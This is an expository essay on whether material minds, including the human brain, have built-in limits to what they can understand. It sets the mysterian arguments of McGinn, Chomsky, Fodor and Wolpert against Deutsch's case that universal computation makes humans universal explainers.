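# Whether a material mind has limits to what it can think, and whether the human brain is the maximum

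## What the question asks

Philosophers and scientists of mind disagree about whether a material mind can think every possible thought. A material mind is one whose thinking is entirely physical, whether it happens in a brain or in something else. No dog has learned algebra, apparently because of how a dog's brain is built. If human thinking also happens in the brain, the brain's structure may likewise prevent people from understanding some truths. One tradition holds that it must, because the brain evolved for survival, not for discovering the nature of things. An opposing tradition holds that a mind able to compute and to explain can understand anything that any other mind can.

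The dispute is about whether every material mind has thoughts it cannot think, and whether the human brain is the highest level a mind can reach. Answering one question leaves the other open. If every material mind has limits, some other mind may still reach truths that humans cannot. The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) allows for this in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, where he imagines a differently built intelligence that finds our deepest puzzles simple and wonders why we cannot solve them. It is also possible that no mind reaches further than ours, if the limits on human thought are just those that logic and physics set for anything made of matter. If a material mind could understand everything, humans might have such a mind, or they might fall short of it while something else does not.

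Calling a mind the "highest" also assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Chomsky points out that ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that humans cannot match without instruments, so a mystery for one species may be easy for another. If two minds could each grasp something that the other could not, neither would be higher. A mind that ran through human thoughts a million times faster would differ from ours only in degree, which does not bear on the dispute. To differ in kind, it would need to have thoughts that we could never have, however long we took.

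### What it is to think a thought

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Around 300 BC, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors are not on the list. For example, the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 gives 30,031, which is 59 times 509, and both of those are primes missing from the list.

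Being able to think something can mean being able to entertain it, know that it is true, understand why it is true, or discover it. A dog, so far as anyone can tell, cannot entertain the thought that the primes never end, because it has no concept of a prime. (Chomsky makes the same point with rats, which cannot be trained to solve a maze based on prime numbers.) An eight-year-old child can entertain the thought once she understands division, and she can know that it is true once a teacher she has good reason to trust tells her. To understand why it is true, she has to follow Euclid's argument, which may take a few more years and some explaining. Most mathematicians did not discover the argument themselves but read it in a book.

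The strength of a claim that some truth is unthinkable depends on which of these abilities it denies. If humans could not discover the truth, a cleverer visitor could still tell it to us. If we could not grasp why it was true, we might still know it and use it. But if we could not entertain it at all, the visitor's explanation would mean nothing to us, as a lecture on Euclid means nothing to a dog. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry (2017) draw a related distinction between representational access, which is being able to state a true theory of something, and psychological grasp, which is the sense of having understood a theory. A student can grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun circles the earth, without gaining access to how the solar system works. The reverse would be a true theory that we can state but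 nobody can make sense of, and whether that can happen matters a good deal to the later argument.

The answer also depends on who is doing the thinking. A mathematician working only in her head will in practice fail to work out whether a certain 300-digit number is prime, but with a computer she will have the answer almost at once. The unaided mind is the brain alone, and the aided mind is the brain working with language, writing, instruments, computers and other people. A civilisation over time is a third case, since it can build on what its dead members found out.

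In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1989) passes over this last difference. He mocks the idea that humans at their present stage of evolution could know everything, and suggests considering the same claim made for Cro-Magnon man. But the Cro-Magnons, early inhabitants of Europe, were anatomically modern humans. The lack of written numerals and teachers quite possibly kept them from Euclid's proof. If so, their ignorance is evidence mainly about what a young civilisation can do, rather than what a brain can do.

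### Closure, problems and mysteries

McGinn's paper also gives the definition on which most of the later debate relies. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to grasp that property or understand that theory. Because the definition concerns types of mind, a child who cannot yet follow Euclid is not closed to his theorems. She has the same type of mind as a mathematician, and her ways of forming concepts will eventually allow her to understand them. A dog is closed to them because its ways of forming concepts never will.

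McGinn holds that closure implies nothing about what exists. There are infinitely many primes whether or not a dog can know it, and the invisible parts of the spectrum are as real as the visible ones. He adds that a mind may be aware of a problem and still be closed to the answer. His example is a mind built on the principles of the philosopher David Hume, in which every idea is a copy of something perceived. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, but it could notice the things that atoms explain, and it would always be puzzled by them. A dog, by contrast, is presumably not puzzled about primes. If humans are closed to something, they might be puzzled by it, as the Humean mind is by what atoms explain, or they might, like the dog, have no sign that they are missing anything.

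Vlerick and Boudry spell out three conditions that a case must meet before it counts as closure:

- The obstacle has to lie in the thinker. Nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but any creature in our place would be as badly off, so this is no defect of human thought. The same goes for predicting a truly random event.
- The obstacle has to hold in principle. A truth that people never learn because they lack the time, the money or the interest lies beyond them only in practice, like the three-hundred-digit number for the mathematician without her computer.
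- The exclusion has to be complete, so that the thinker cannot produce any true theory of the thing at all.

A thought can be impossible "in principle" for physical or logical reasons. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, notes that McGinn and his allies have physical impossibility in mind. Beings with brains like ours could not have the thought, even though it contains no contradiction. Since this limit depends on the kind of brain, a different kind might lack it.

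Chomsky divides the unknown in the same way, into problems, which humans have not solved but could, and mysteries, which their nature prevents them from solving. Vlerick gives the example of heredity, which was a problem even before Crick and Watson worked out the structure of DNA, when nobody knew how it worked. But heredity would have looked much the same in 1900 if it had been a mystery. Chomsky, as Vlerick reads him, does not think anyone can draw the boundary sharply, though in his 2014 lecture he hopes that experiment might sharpen it. McGinn is bolder and names a specific mystery, how the brain gives rise to consciousness.

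Hardly anyone in this debate denies that the human mind has cognitive constraints, which are built-in features that shape or restrict how it represents things. Having such constraints does not by definition make the mind unable to grasp certain facts, so that conclusion needs an argument.

### Universal computation

The opposing tradition starts from a discovery the mathematician Alan Turing made in 1936. He described an imaginary device that moves along a paper tape, reads one symbol at a time, and writes or erases symbols according to a finite table of rules. He showed that a single such device can do the work of any other if its tape starts with a description of the other's rules. Such a device is called a universal computer. Given the right program and enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. An ordinary laptop is a universal computer, except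 that its memory is finite.

Alonzo Church had defined computation in different terms shortly before Turing did, and the two definitions turned out to cover the same functions. This led to the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out by following fixed rules step by step, with unlimited paper and no ingenuity. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because a proof would need a formal definition of "following fixed rules", which is an informal notion.

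The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim, about matter in general. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he writes that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could imitate everything the laws of physics require physical objects to do, in as much detail as one likes. He thinks this follows from the known laws of physics. If he is right, a computer could imitate a brain, and no special kind of matter would give a thinker computational power that a computer must lack.

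This does not yet make every brain universal. Even if a computer could imitate a dog's brain, that would not enable the dog to run the computer's programs. A mathematician with pencil and paper can carry out any program by hand if she has long enough, but carrying out a program is not the same as understanding something. A clerk could follow a recipe for listing primes all his life and never ask whether the list ends. Getting from universal computation to universal understanding therefore needs a further argument. Deutsch offers one through the idea of a universal explainer, a being that can create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all.

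### Older forms of the dispute

For much of the history of philosophy, philosophers took the range of things the intellect can think about as evidence that it was not material. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued in *On the Soul* that the intellect must be unmixed with the body because it can think all things, and that it has no organ in the way that sight has the eye. In the thirteenth century, Aquinas argued in *Summa Theologiae* that humans can know all bodies through the intellect, but that whatever knows certain things cannot have any of them in its own nature, because that would keep it from knowing the rest. His example was a sick man whose tongue is coated with a bitter humour, so that everything tastes bitter to him. Aquinas concluded that the intellect is not a body, since an intellect with the nature of a body could not know all bodies.

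Aquinas's argument is weakest in its comparison with the tongue. A bitter coating spoils taste because tasting works by contact with the same sort of stuff. Representing a thing need not work like that, since one can write the word "ink" in ink. Still, people continued to link a bodily nature with a restricted range, as Aquinas did, even after rejecting his conclusion. Anyone who accepts that link and believes that the intellect is bodily has to infer that there are bodies it cannot know. The modern case for closure works in much the same way, with evolution in place of the bitter humour, while Deutsch's side rejects the link between being bodily and having a restricted range.

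James Ross's *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992) is a modern defence of the immaterial intellect. His argument depends on how definite thought is, not how much it can grasp. A calculator's behaviour fits addition, but it fits equally well a rule that agrees with addition on every number the machine will ever handle and differs on others. Ross held that nothing physical settles which rule the machine follows, whereas a person who adds is definitely adding, so adding cannot be a purely physical process. A materialist may reply that people are as finite as calculators and that their adding is no more definite. If Ross is right, the limits of material minds are not the limits of human understanding, and everything that follows assumes he is wrong.

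René Descartes, in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), called reason a universal instrument, useful in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He too concluded that reason was not mechanical. Chomsky stresses the role of language in this argument. People constantly say new things that suit the occasion without being caused by it, and Descartes thought no machine could do so. But Descartes did not think reason was unlimited. According to Chomsky, he suspected that we may lack the intelligence to understand how our own minds work. Universal computers have since weakened the contrast between reason and machines, because one arrangement of parts can now perform any computation.

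By the end of the seventeenth century, John Locke was willing to suppose that God had given matter the power to think, and later writers attributed this power to nature instead. In 1781, Immanuel Kant argued that human understanding works through fixed categories that it brings to experience. According to Vlerick, Kant considered these categories necessary for any thinking being. But if natural selection shaped the forms of human thought, they are accidents of one lineage, and another lineage might have evolved different ones.

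Charles Darwin worried both that some questions are beyond the human mind and that its convictions may be unreliable. These worries are distinct, since a mind could be reliable about everything it can think while much else stayed closed to it. He expressed the first in a letter to the botanist Asa Gray of 22 May 1860, now online at the Darwin Correspondence Project, where he wrote that the question of design in nature was too deep for human minds and compared people who take it up to a dog speculating about Newton's mind. He expressed the second in 1881, when he told the philosopher William Graham of a "horrid doubt" whether the convictions of a mind descended from those of lower animals deserve any trust. That letter, which the archive Epsilon holds as *To William Graham 3 July 1881*, raises the doubt about one conviction in particular, that the universe is not the result of chance. The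 philosopher Alvin Plantinga has used it in an argument that evolution without God would undermine nearly all human beliefs. Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, goes through Darwin's letters and autobiography and finds a narrower doubt, about abstruse metaphysics and theology and about beliefs that rest on intuition instead of evidence. It would not extend to Euclid's theorem, which has a proof. Graham replied in *Letter no. 13268* that he could not see the force of even the narrower doubt, since evolution cast no suspicion on human reasoning.

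### The views in dispute

McGinn, Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor hold that evolution has left the human brain unable to grasp some truths. Deutsch holds that humans are universal explainers, so they can understand anything that any mind could. People also disagree about how far a mind could surpass ours. Some expect that possible minds could exceed ours as much as ours exceeds a dog's. Others expect that a better mind would mostly have our kind of thoughts, with more speed and memory.

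## The view that evolution left the human brain closed to some truths

Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn think it would be as odd to expect a human brain to understand every truth as to expect a human stomach, which evolved for a particular diet, to digest every substance. Vlerick, who draws the comparison with the stomach, distinguishes two ways they argue for this. Fodor and Chomsky examine the mind and conclude that some truths must be beyond it, though they cannot say which. McGinn examines particular problems that philosophers have failed to solve and concludes that the human mind is the wrong kind to solve them. David Wolpert, who works on physics and computation at the Santa Fe Institute, has since added arguments from the resources that thinking uses and from the record of other species.

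### What a built-in structure rules out

Fodor's argument begins with the fact that people learn. A brick learns nothing, because it has no mental structure, so anything that does learn must have some structure before it starts. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, points out that even a Turing machine needs some built-in parts, and that a believable model of the mind would need a good deal more. Later in the book, in a passage that Vlerick quotes, he finds it "hard to see how" a theory could credit the mind with such structure and not imply some limits on what it can believe. Vlerick sets the argument out roughly like this:

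1. Human minds have built-in structure.
2. A mind with built-in structure can hold only some of the beliefs there could be.
3. A mind that can hold only some beliefs must miss some important truths.
4. So there are important truths that human minds cannot think.

The speed at which people learn gives the second premise some support. Suppose a child sees three dogs and hears the word "dog" each time. The word might mean dogs, animals, furry things, or dogs seen before Christmas. Three examples cannot settle which, so a child who learns the word that quickly must be disposed to try some meanings before others. But a disposition to try some ideas first does not stop anyone from reaching the others later, when the first ones have failed. To establish a real limit, Fodor must show that the mind's structure excludes some beliefs altogether.

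Fodor's theory of concepts would limit what people can think. In 1981 he argued that all our basic concepts, those we do not build from other concepts, are innate. To learn a concept, he thought, is to guess what it applies to and then check the guess, and nobody can guess that a word applies to red things without already having the concept of red. If people can form new concepts only by combining old ones, the innate ones determine everything a human being could ever think. The range may be infinite and still leave things out. Someone who starts with the number 2 and can only multiply will produce 4, 8, 16 and so on without end, but never 3. Fodor concludes, in a line that Vlerick quotes, that "we have no guarantee that the concepts required to build true science" fall within our range.

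Fodor also disputes the idea that a mind made of simple, general parts could give itself whatever structure it needed. Logicians have shown that a few basic operations, repeated often enough, can make up a computation of any complexity. Fodor argues that this does not prove that any learning process could combine those operations in the right way from what experience supplies.

But his theory of concepts implies that Aristotle was born with the concept of a proton, or at least with the makings of it, which Vlerick finds very implausible. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the case for closure. If evolution gave people the makings of "proton" thousands of years before they had any use for them, the innate stock of concepts is far richer than survival required, which makes it harder to be confident that the makings of any other concept are missing.

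The third premise is weaker still. Having no guarantee that we possess the right concepts doesn't show that we lack any of them. The beliefs that our minds exclude might all be false, or they might be other ways of expressing truths that we can reach in our own way, a possibility Vlerick raises against Fodor.

### A faculty for doing science

Chomsky reaches the same conclusion through a comparison with language. Children learn the grammar of their first language from scraps of conversation that fit many possible grammars. He explains this by an innate "universal grammar", which narrows the options enough for them to learn from these scraps. This endowment lets a child learn any human language easily, but it would also prevent the child from picking up a language built on very different principles. Chomsky suggests that people also have a "science-forming faculty", which supplies the concepts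 and principles they use to build theories. He wrote in 2000 that, like other biological systems, it "has its potential scope and limits". The differently built intelligence he imagines would have a different faculty.

This adds to Fodor's argument by making the limit a consequence of the ability. In 1989 McGinn, citing Chomsky, suggested that whatever makes people good at the science of matter in motion may also make them bad at the science of consciousness. He no longer found the idea impressive in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, an undated essay on his website. There he asks why being good at knowing some things should make anyone bad at knowing others, and remarks that some animals do have eyes in the back of their heads. The link is most convincing where evidence is scarce, because a predisposition towards some theories then makes others harder to find. It is less convincing for a science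 that has centuries to collect evidence.

The comparison with language also has a gap. Vlerick notes that humans could not acquire an alien language the way young children acquire their first one. Adult linguists might still work it out slowly, as people work out a code, and science is much more like the linguists' work than the child's. So if Chomsky is right about language, we should expect some true theories not to come naturally to us, but he needs a further reason to think we will never reach them.

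### Problems that do not break into parts

McGinn is sure that some property of the brain, which he calls P, accounts for consciousness, and that some theory describes P without appeal to miracles. He compares this to the origin of life from lifeless matter, which had an explanation before anyone knew what it was. He then asks how humans could ever form a concept of P.

One way to look for P would be introspection. I am aware of my pain through introspection, but however hard I look, I cannot see how the pain depends on my brain. The other way would be to study the brain. McGinn argues that the senses present things as laid out in space, and that no arrangement of things in space seems able to explain why there is any experience. Scientists do form ideas of things no one can see. People got the idea of a molecule, for example, by imagining much smaller versions of the objects around them.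 But McGinn thinks that when scientists reason from physical observations, they add only what they need to explain those observations. Since they never need consciousness to explain what they observe in a brain, they never need P either.

In a separate argument, McGinn claims that even if humans could explain how their own brains produce experience, they could not explain how a bat's brain does. A general theory of how brains produce experience would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. He says anyone who understood that explanation would have to know what the experience is like, and humans cannot know this.

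On this account, the obstacle is that we form our concepts of the brain and of experience from perception and introspection, not that the answer is complicated. McGinn points out that consciousness appeared early in evolution and is common among animals, so the theory of it may well be simpler than theories people already have. Even much greater intelligence would not help our descendants if they still formed these concepts in the same way. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, an article about McGinn in the *London Review of Books*, Fodor allowed that we may be "smart in the wrong way". A mind that could solve the problem might have to think about brains the way we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. McGinn leaves open whether such a mind is possible. If it is not, no mind could solve the problem, and our failure to solve it would not be evidence that another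 mind could understand more than ours.

A weak point of the argument is that it considers looking inward and looking at brains separately. Researchers can record what people report feeling together with what their brains are doing, and a theory of the combined record might need a linking property that neither half requires alone. The argument also has an awkward precedent in Locke, from whom McGinn takes his main idea. Locke thought that our faculties would never let us understand what makes matter solid, and McGinn admits that Locke now looks wrong about this.

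In his 1993 book *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn offered a more general account of what human minds can understand. He called it CALM, for "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings". The conjecture is that people understand a subject by finding its basic elements and the rules by which these combine into larger things. Physics builds tables and planets out of particles, linguistics builds sentences out of words and sounds, and geometry builds solids out of lines and planes. Consciousness, McGinn argues, does not come from parts of the brain in any such way. He says the same of the self, meaning, free will and knowledge. If people can understand only what they can take apart like this, and some things do not come apart like this, it follows that people cannot understand those things. (Free will was a late addition. In the 1989 paper McGinn thought that its trouble lay in an incoherent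 concept, with no hidden property to find.)

The psychologist Steven Pinker defended a milder version in 1997, which Vlerick summarises. On his account, the mind gets its power from combining simple symbols according to rules, much as a sentence combines words. The problems that have always baffled philosophers are what Pinker calls "holistic and everywhere-at-once". The self is not a sum of body parts or brain states, and a free choice does not seem to be one more link in a chain of causes. He suggests that these problems may be a poor match for the sort of computer that natural selection gave us. McGinn is much more confident. In *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, the broadcaster Robert Lawrence Kuhn quotes McGinn's description, from 2000, of the bond between mind and brain as "a mystery that human intelligence will never unravel".

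That confidence is hard to justify from CALM. McGinn described it as a "stab" at a theory of human thought that nobody yet has. Vlerick doubts that it covers even existing sciences, since economics, epidemiology and climate science rely heavily on statistics and do not seem to build their subjects out of elements in this way. The claim that consciousness has no suitable parts is also shaky, because it rests largely on how consciousness seems to us. McGinn warned against trusting such impressions in his 1989 paper, arguing that what is hard for us to grasp may be quite simple in itself. The remaining evidence is a long record of failure, which might mean either that the problem is closed to us or that the science is young. McGinn concedes that this record is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

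### What survival would pay for

None of these arguments gives a reason why evolution would have stopped short of a mind that can understand everything. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, suggests that the reason is that thinking takes a lot of energy. Weight for weight, the brain uses more energy than any other organ except the heart and liver, and it uses a great deal even at rest. Wolpert reads much of neuroscience as showing that brains are organised to do as little processing as they need to.

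Wolpert supports this with the rarity of high intelligence. Evolution has produced eyes, immune systems and ears that can pick out one voice in a crowd, all of which are very complicated and common across species. If abstract intelligence were a net advantage, one would expect it to be common too. He concludes that for most animals it has not been, and that humans should be expected to have only the mental abilities that let a social omnivore survive in the forests and savannas of Africa.

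The argument for closure needs a further premise, that a complete science requires some ability that neither helped our ancestors survive nor came as a by-product of one that did. Such an ability would have used energy and brought no benefit, so selection should have left us without it. Wolpert assumes without argument that such abilities exist.

McGinn has come to rely on the same reasoning. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he explains closure by saying that omniscience is logically possible but would take too many biological resources. In *Brain Specialization and Cognitive Closure*, another undated essay, he compares the brain with the heart. An animal does not need a heart that can pump up tyres or a brain that can answer every conceivable question. He also asks how two limited cerebral hemispheres could add up to something unlimited. Computers suggest an answer, at least for computation,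 because the switches in a laptop together make a universal computer even though each can do only one trivial thing.

Brain tissue uses so much energy that we have good reason to doubt evolution would build an ability solely to understand the universe. But people can understand some things with abilities that evolved for other purposes. They discovered general relativity, for example, which was no use to anyone on the savanna. McGinn accepts in a footnote that people know many things they never needed to know, as by-products of useful faculties, and that one has to consider case by case which truths we can learn this way. That concession greatly weakens the argument, because whether a truth is closed to us now depends on whether some useful faculty also lets us understand it, and we can't infer that from how much energy brain tissue uses. Wolpert raises the difficulty himself when he asks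 why brains that evolved on the savanna can do modern mathematics.

### Counting the species that fall short

Wolpert has another argument that does not depend on natural selection. He asks whether each of the other species that have ever lived on Earth, which he puts in the billions, lacks some ability needed to understand physical reality fully. The answer is yes every time, because human science contains things that no member of those species could understand. We cannot answer the question for ourselves, since we might not notice what we lacked. Wolpert proposes treating humans as the next case in the series and applying the rule of succession, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's method for predicting the next case from a run of earlier ones.

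According to the rule, if an event has happened in *s* out of *n* trials, the probability that it will happen in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Laplace assumed that the event has a fixed chance *p* of happening in each trial, that the trials are independent, and that initially every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the event then happens in all *n* trials, high values of *p* become more credible than low ones, in proportion to *pⁿ*. The average of *p*, weighted this way, is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

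With one deficient species on record, the probability that the next species is also deficient would be 2/3. With ten, it would be 11/12, or about 92 per cent. With a billion, the chance that humans are the exception would be one in 1,000,000,002.

Wolpert admits that the argument is crude, and two of its assumptions fail badly. First, we chose a standard that all other species were bound to fail, since we know they lack something only because they cannot follow our science. The same calculation would give humans about one chance in a billion of being able to follow Euclid's proof about the primes, because a billion other species cannot follow it. Yet humans can. The rule goes wrong because it treats humans as a typical next case when we already know that they are exceptional in the relevant ability. Understanding the whole of physical reality is far harder than following Euclid, and humans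 may well be unable to do it, but counting the species that cannot follow Euclid does not give us the odds.

The species are also not independent trials. A thousand kinds of beetle, for example, all inherited much the same brain from a common ancestor. Suppose, for illustration, that the whole record amounts to three independent trials, one each for mammals, birds, and octopuses and their relatives. The probability that humans are deficient then falls to 4/5. Laplace's rule gives 1/2 before anyone has looked at a single species, so much of that 4/5 comes from his starting assumption.

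Wolpert also argues that, over the history of life, the most intelligent species of each era has tended to surpass its predecessors, and the range of mental abilities across all species has grown. He infers that if both trends continue, future organisms will have kinds of mental ability that no living species has, including humans. This may be right, but a new ability need not reveal new truths. An animal that evolved a sense of magnetism would add to the range of abilities on Earth without understanding anything about magnetism that physicists do not.

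### Dogs, chimpanzees and paramecia

People who believe in closure often compare humans with other animals. McGinn mentions armadillos, which cannot do elementary arithmetic, and monkeys, which presumably cannot form the concept of an electron. The astronomer Martin Rees has often said that a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory, and that some aspects of reality may likewise be beyond human brains. The biologist Richard Dawkins argued in a 2005 talk that our brains evolved to cope with medium-sized objects moving at medium speeds, which may be why the rest of the universe seems so strange.

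Dawkins took his theme from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who suspected in the 1920s that the universe is "queerer than we can suppose". People often quote the remark to support the view that some truths are closed to us, but Haldane may not have meant it that way. Wolpert points out that Haldane also expected us one day to look at existence "from the point of view of non-human minds". If we could do that, the strangeness would not be permanently beyond our understanding.

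The comparisons establish that some material minds are closed to some truths. The chimpanzee is the most interesting case because it is so closely related to us. If a fairly small change in the brain made quantum theory understandable to humans, another change of the same size might allow a mind to understand things we cannot imagine. But the small change might instead have carried our ancestors over a threshold, beyond which a mind can understand anything that any mind could. Either way, chimpanzees would be unable to understand quantum theory, so we cannot use the comparison to choose between these possibilities without some account of what the change was.

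The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to all such comparisons in a public debate, The Conversation reports. He argued that a dog cannot even understand the question of whether there is a largest prime, whereas humans do understand the questions they supposedly cannot answer. McGinn can reply with his Humean mind, an imagined mind that notices problems it can never solve. Because it is imagined, this example shows at most that a mind could be in that position.

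Wolpert's comparison with a paramecium avoids Dennett's objection. This single-celled organism cannot even conceive of asking a question about reality. Wolpert wonders whether understanding reality requires something as basic as the idea of a question that humans will never be able to conceive of. If so, our skill at asking questions is no evidence that we can understand everything, because there would be things we cannot ask about.

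Wolpert finds a hint of such a limit in mathematics. Every written proof, like every spoken sentence, is a finite string of symbols from a finite list. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if a form of expression that evolved for talk around the campfire also suited the whole of reality. An ant that described the world in scent trails might be just as pleased with how well its descriptions worked. A more ordinary explanation for why proofs look like language is that mathematicians write them for other people to read, but this doesn't settle whether some parts of reality are beyond what proofs can express. Wolpert accepts that his own essay is a finite string of symbols and that his argument may therefore be incomplete.

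### Whether closure would be likely or certain

Only Fodor's and McGinn's arguments are deductively valid, so only they would make closure certain if we granted all their premises. Neither man has shown that his premises are certain. Fodor assumes that every limit on belief shuts out some important truth, and his main support for this is that he finds the alternative hard to imagine. McGinn relies on either his account of how people form the concept of P or his conjecture about how they understand anything. Even if McGinn were right, closure would be only biologically necessary or, as he puts it, "de facto not de jure".

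Chomsky's comparison with language makes closure likely if doing science depends on a special faculty with fixed principles. Wolpert's argument about the resources the brain uses also makes closure likely, but only for someone who already accepts that a complete science needs abilities that were useless to our ancestors and were not by-products of useful ones. His rule of succession can never yield certainty, since (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) is less than 1 for any number of species *n*. The comparisons with animals are a reason to take closure seriously, but they don't establish how probable it is.

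McGinn also makes a more specific claim than Fodor and Chomsky, one that a discovery could refute. If scientists explained consciousness, he would be wrong about the mystery he has done most to defend. Fodor and Chomsky claim only that some truth is beyond us, and they could still say so after any discovery.

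## The view that a mind able to explain anything can explain everything

Deutsch accepts that the human brain evolved and is made of ordinary matter, but he denies that either fact puts any truth out of its reach. He regards the brain as a computer, and holds that what a computer can compute does not depend on how it came to exist. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he applies this to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), machines that can think as people do, which some people fear would be as far above us as we are above insects. Deutsch replies that "all thinking is a form of computation", and that a computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. "Hence human brains can think anything that AGIs can", he writes, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove. He makes the same argument about extraterrestrials.

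The argument runs as follows:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is a universal computer.
4. Technology can give the brain as much speed and memory as any other thinker has.
5. So humans can think anything that any mind can think.

### Brains as computers

The second premise is Turing's discovery of 1936. Deutsch bases the first on his claim that a computer can imitate any physical object. In *The Mathematicians' Misconception* (2018), his Dirac Medal talk, he points out that the claim does not follow from Turing's mathematics. Falling stones could have obeyed a rule that no computer could work out, and we can learn only from physics that they don't. In 1985 Deutsch published a proof, based on quantum theory, that a universal quantum computer could imitate any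 physical object. A quantum computer uses quantum effects to do some calculations faster than an ordinary computer, but both compute the same functions of whole numbers. So if quantum theory is right, an ordinary computer with enough memory could imitate a brain, though perhaps very slowly.

Deutsch expects a deeper theory to replace quantum theory one day, so he does not regard the matter as closed. But his argument rests on more than an analogy between minds and computers. The philosopher John Searle complained that people always compare the mind to the latest machine, and that before computers they chose steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch replied in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* (in a passage included in Nat Eliason's extracts from the book) that a computer, unlike a steam engine, can imitate other physical things.

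Imitating a thing is not always the same as doing it. Searle often pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Thinking may be more like adding, since a computer that imitates a pocket calculator really does add. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) argues, on different grounds, that no description of atoms picks out everything that counts as a vehicle or a game, because what makes something a game is its purpose. The same problem would defeat any attempt to define thinking in terms of atoms. But a computer could imitate one particular brain without such a definition, just as a camera can film a chess match without a definition of a game.

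Deutsch defended the third and fourth premises in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said our hardware limits us only in speed and memory. He argued that if an extraterrestrial's brain had a part specialised for ideas that we lack, that part would be another computer exchanging signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device that computed the same signals could therefore do the same job in a human head.

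McGinn could accept this and keep his view. He defined closure for types of mind, and a woman with an artificial alien brain part arguably has a new type of mind. If she now understands something she could not have learned before through any amount of study, her old type of mind was closed to it.

### The jump to universality

People often improve a system bit by bit until one small change lets it do everything of a certain kind. Deutsch calls this the jump to universality. In writing, one of his examples, a script with a picture for each word needs a new picture for every new word, while an alphabet of about two dozen letters can spell every word in the language, including words nobody has coined yet. Deutsch notes that some historians believe people had the idea of an alphabet only once, among the predecessors of the Phoenicians, and that every later alphabet descends from theirs or was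 inspired by it.

Numerals made a similar jump. The largest of the seven Roman letters is M, for 1,000, so a Roman who used only those letters would have needed a thousand Ms to write a million. A new letter for a million would help, but much larger numbers would still need long strings of that letter. In our system, a digit's value depends on its place, so the 3 in 300 is worth a hundred times the 3 in 43. With this rule and ten digits, people can write any whole number, and a million takes only seven digits.

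In the nineteenth century, the inventor Charles Babbage designed a machine, the Difference Engine, that could work out only formulas such as *x*² + *x* + 41. According to Deutsch, Babbage realised that a few simple additions would turn it into the Analytical Engine, which could have computed anything a modern computer can. Babbage never built it. Deutsch suspects that Ada Lovelace, who wrote about the design, was the first to understand how much such a machine could do beyond arithmetic. She foresaw that it could compose music and play chess.

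Universal systems also have to correct errors. A listener who recognises a word spoken in a strong accent can repeat it without the accent, so the odd pronunciation isn't passed on. *Book Review*, an online summary of Deutsch's book, uses this example to explain why Deutsch thinks universal systems must be digital, that is, built from a fixed set of distinct symbols. Without such a set, small errors would build up until a long computation produced nonsense.

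These examples show that a small change can give a system unlimited range, even if its makers did not want that range. They weaken the argument that a mind must be limited because the brain had humble origins. But each jump covers only one domain. An alphabet that can spell every word in a language cannot record a tune, and although ten digits can write every whole number, no finite string of them gives the square root of 2 exactly. Deutsch's conclusion follows only if explanation is a domain with its own jump and humans have made it.

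### From computing to explaining

The chip in a modern washing machine is a universal computer, but it understands nothing. Deutsch used this example in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, where he told Pinker that a universal machine lacks knowledge above all. Someone could program it to speak any language, but it comes with almost nothing built in. In his 2012 essay, Deutsch blamed the failure to build a thinking machine on philosophy, because nobody had worked out what its program would have to do.

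Deutsch takes his own answer from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that thinkers reach explanations by guessing, looking for faults in their guesses, and guessing again, rather than by reading them off from what they observe. Deutsch calls an explanation good if it accounts for what we see and is hard to vary, meaning that changing any detail would spoil it. *Book Review* gives the example of a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold. The theory is easy to test but not worth testing, because the amount could just as well have been two kilograms and the theory does not explain how grass could cure anything.

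A universal explainer could use this method on anything. Deutsch thinks that an explainer confined to certain subjects would eventually get stuck even within them. He asked Pinker to imagine people in 1900 who wanted to know how to generate as much electricity as they liked in the year 2000. Part of the answer lay in the uranium atom, which nobody would have listed as relevant. A machine unable to think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power, and any other list of subjects drawn up in advance would sooner or later have left out something vital.

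If Deutsch is right, a creative mind with limits would encounter problems it could not solve. But McGinn and Pinker believe that humans have already encountered some. The uranium example does not settle whether we are the unlimited thinker or the stuck one. Deutsch can reply that people in every age have had problems they could not solve, and that later generations solved many of them.

Deutsch claims that our understanding can always improve, not that anyone will ever know everything. When the economist Tyler Cowen (2021) told him he was sure he could never understand the distribution of the prime numbers, whatever mathematicians might prove about it, Deutsch answered that in this sense nobody fully understands anything. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he said that "nothing worth understanding will always remain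 a mystery", and that consciousness was well worth understanding. This directly contradicts McGinn. However, the word "worth" would let someone dismiss any lasting mystery as not worth the trouble.
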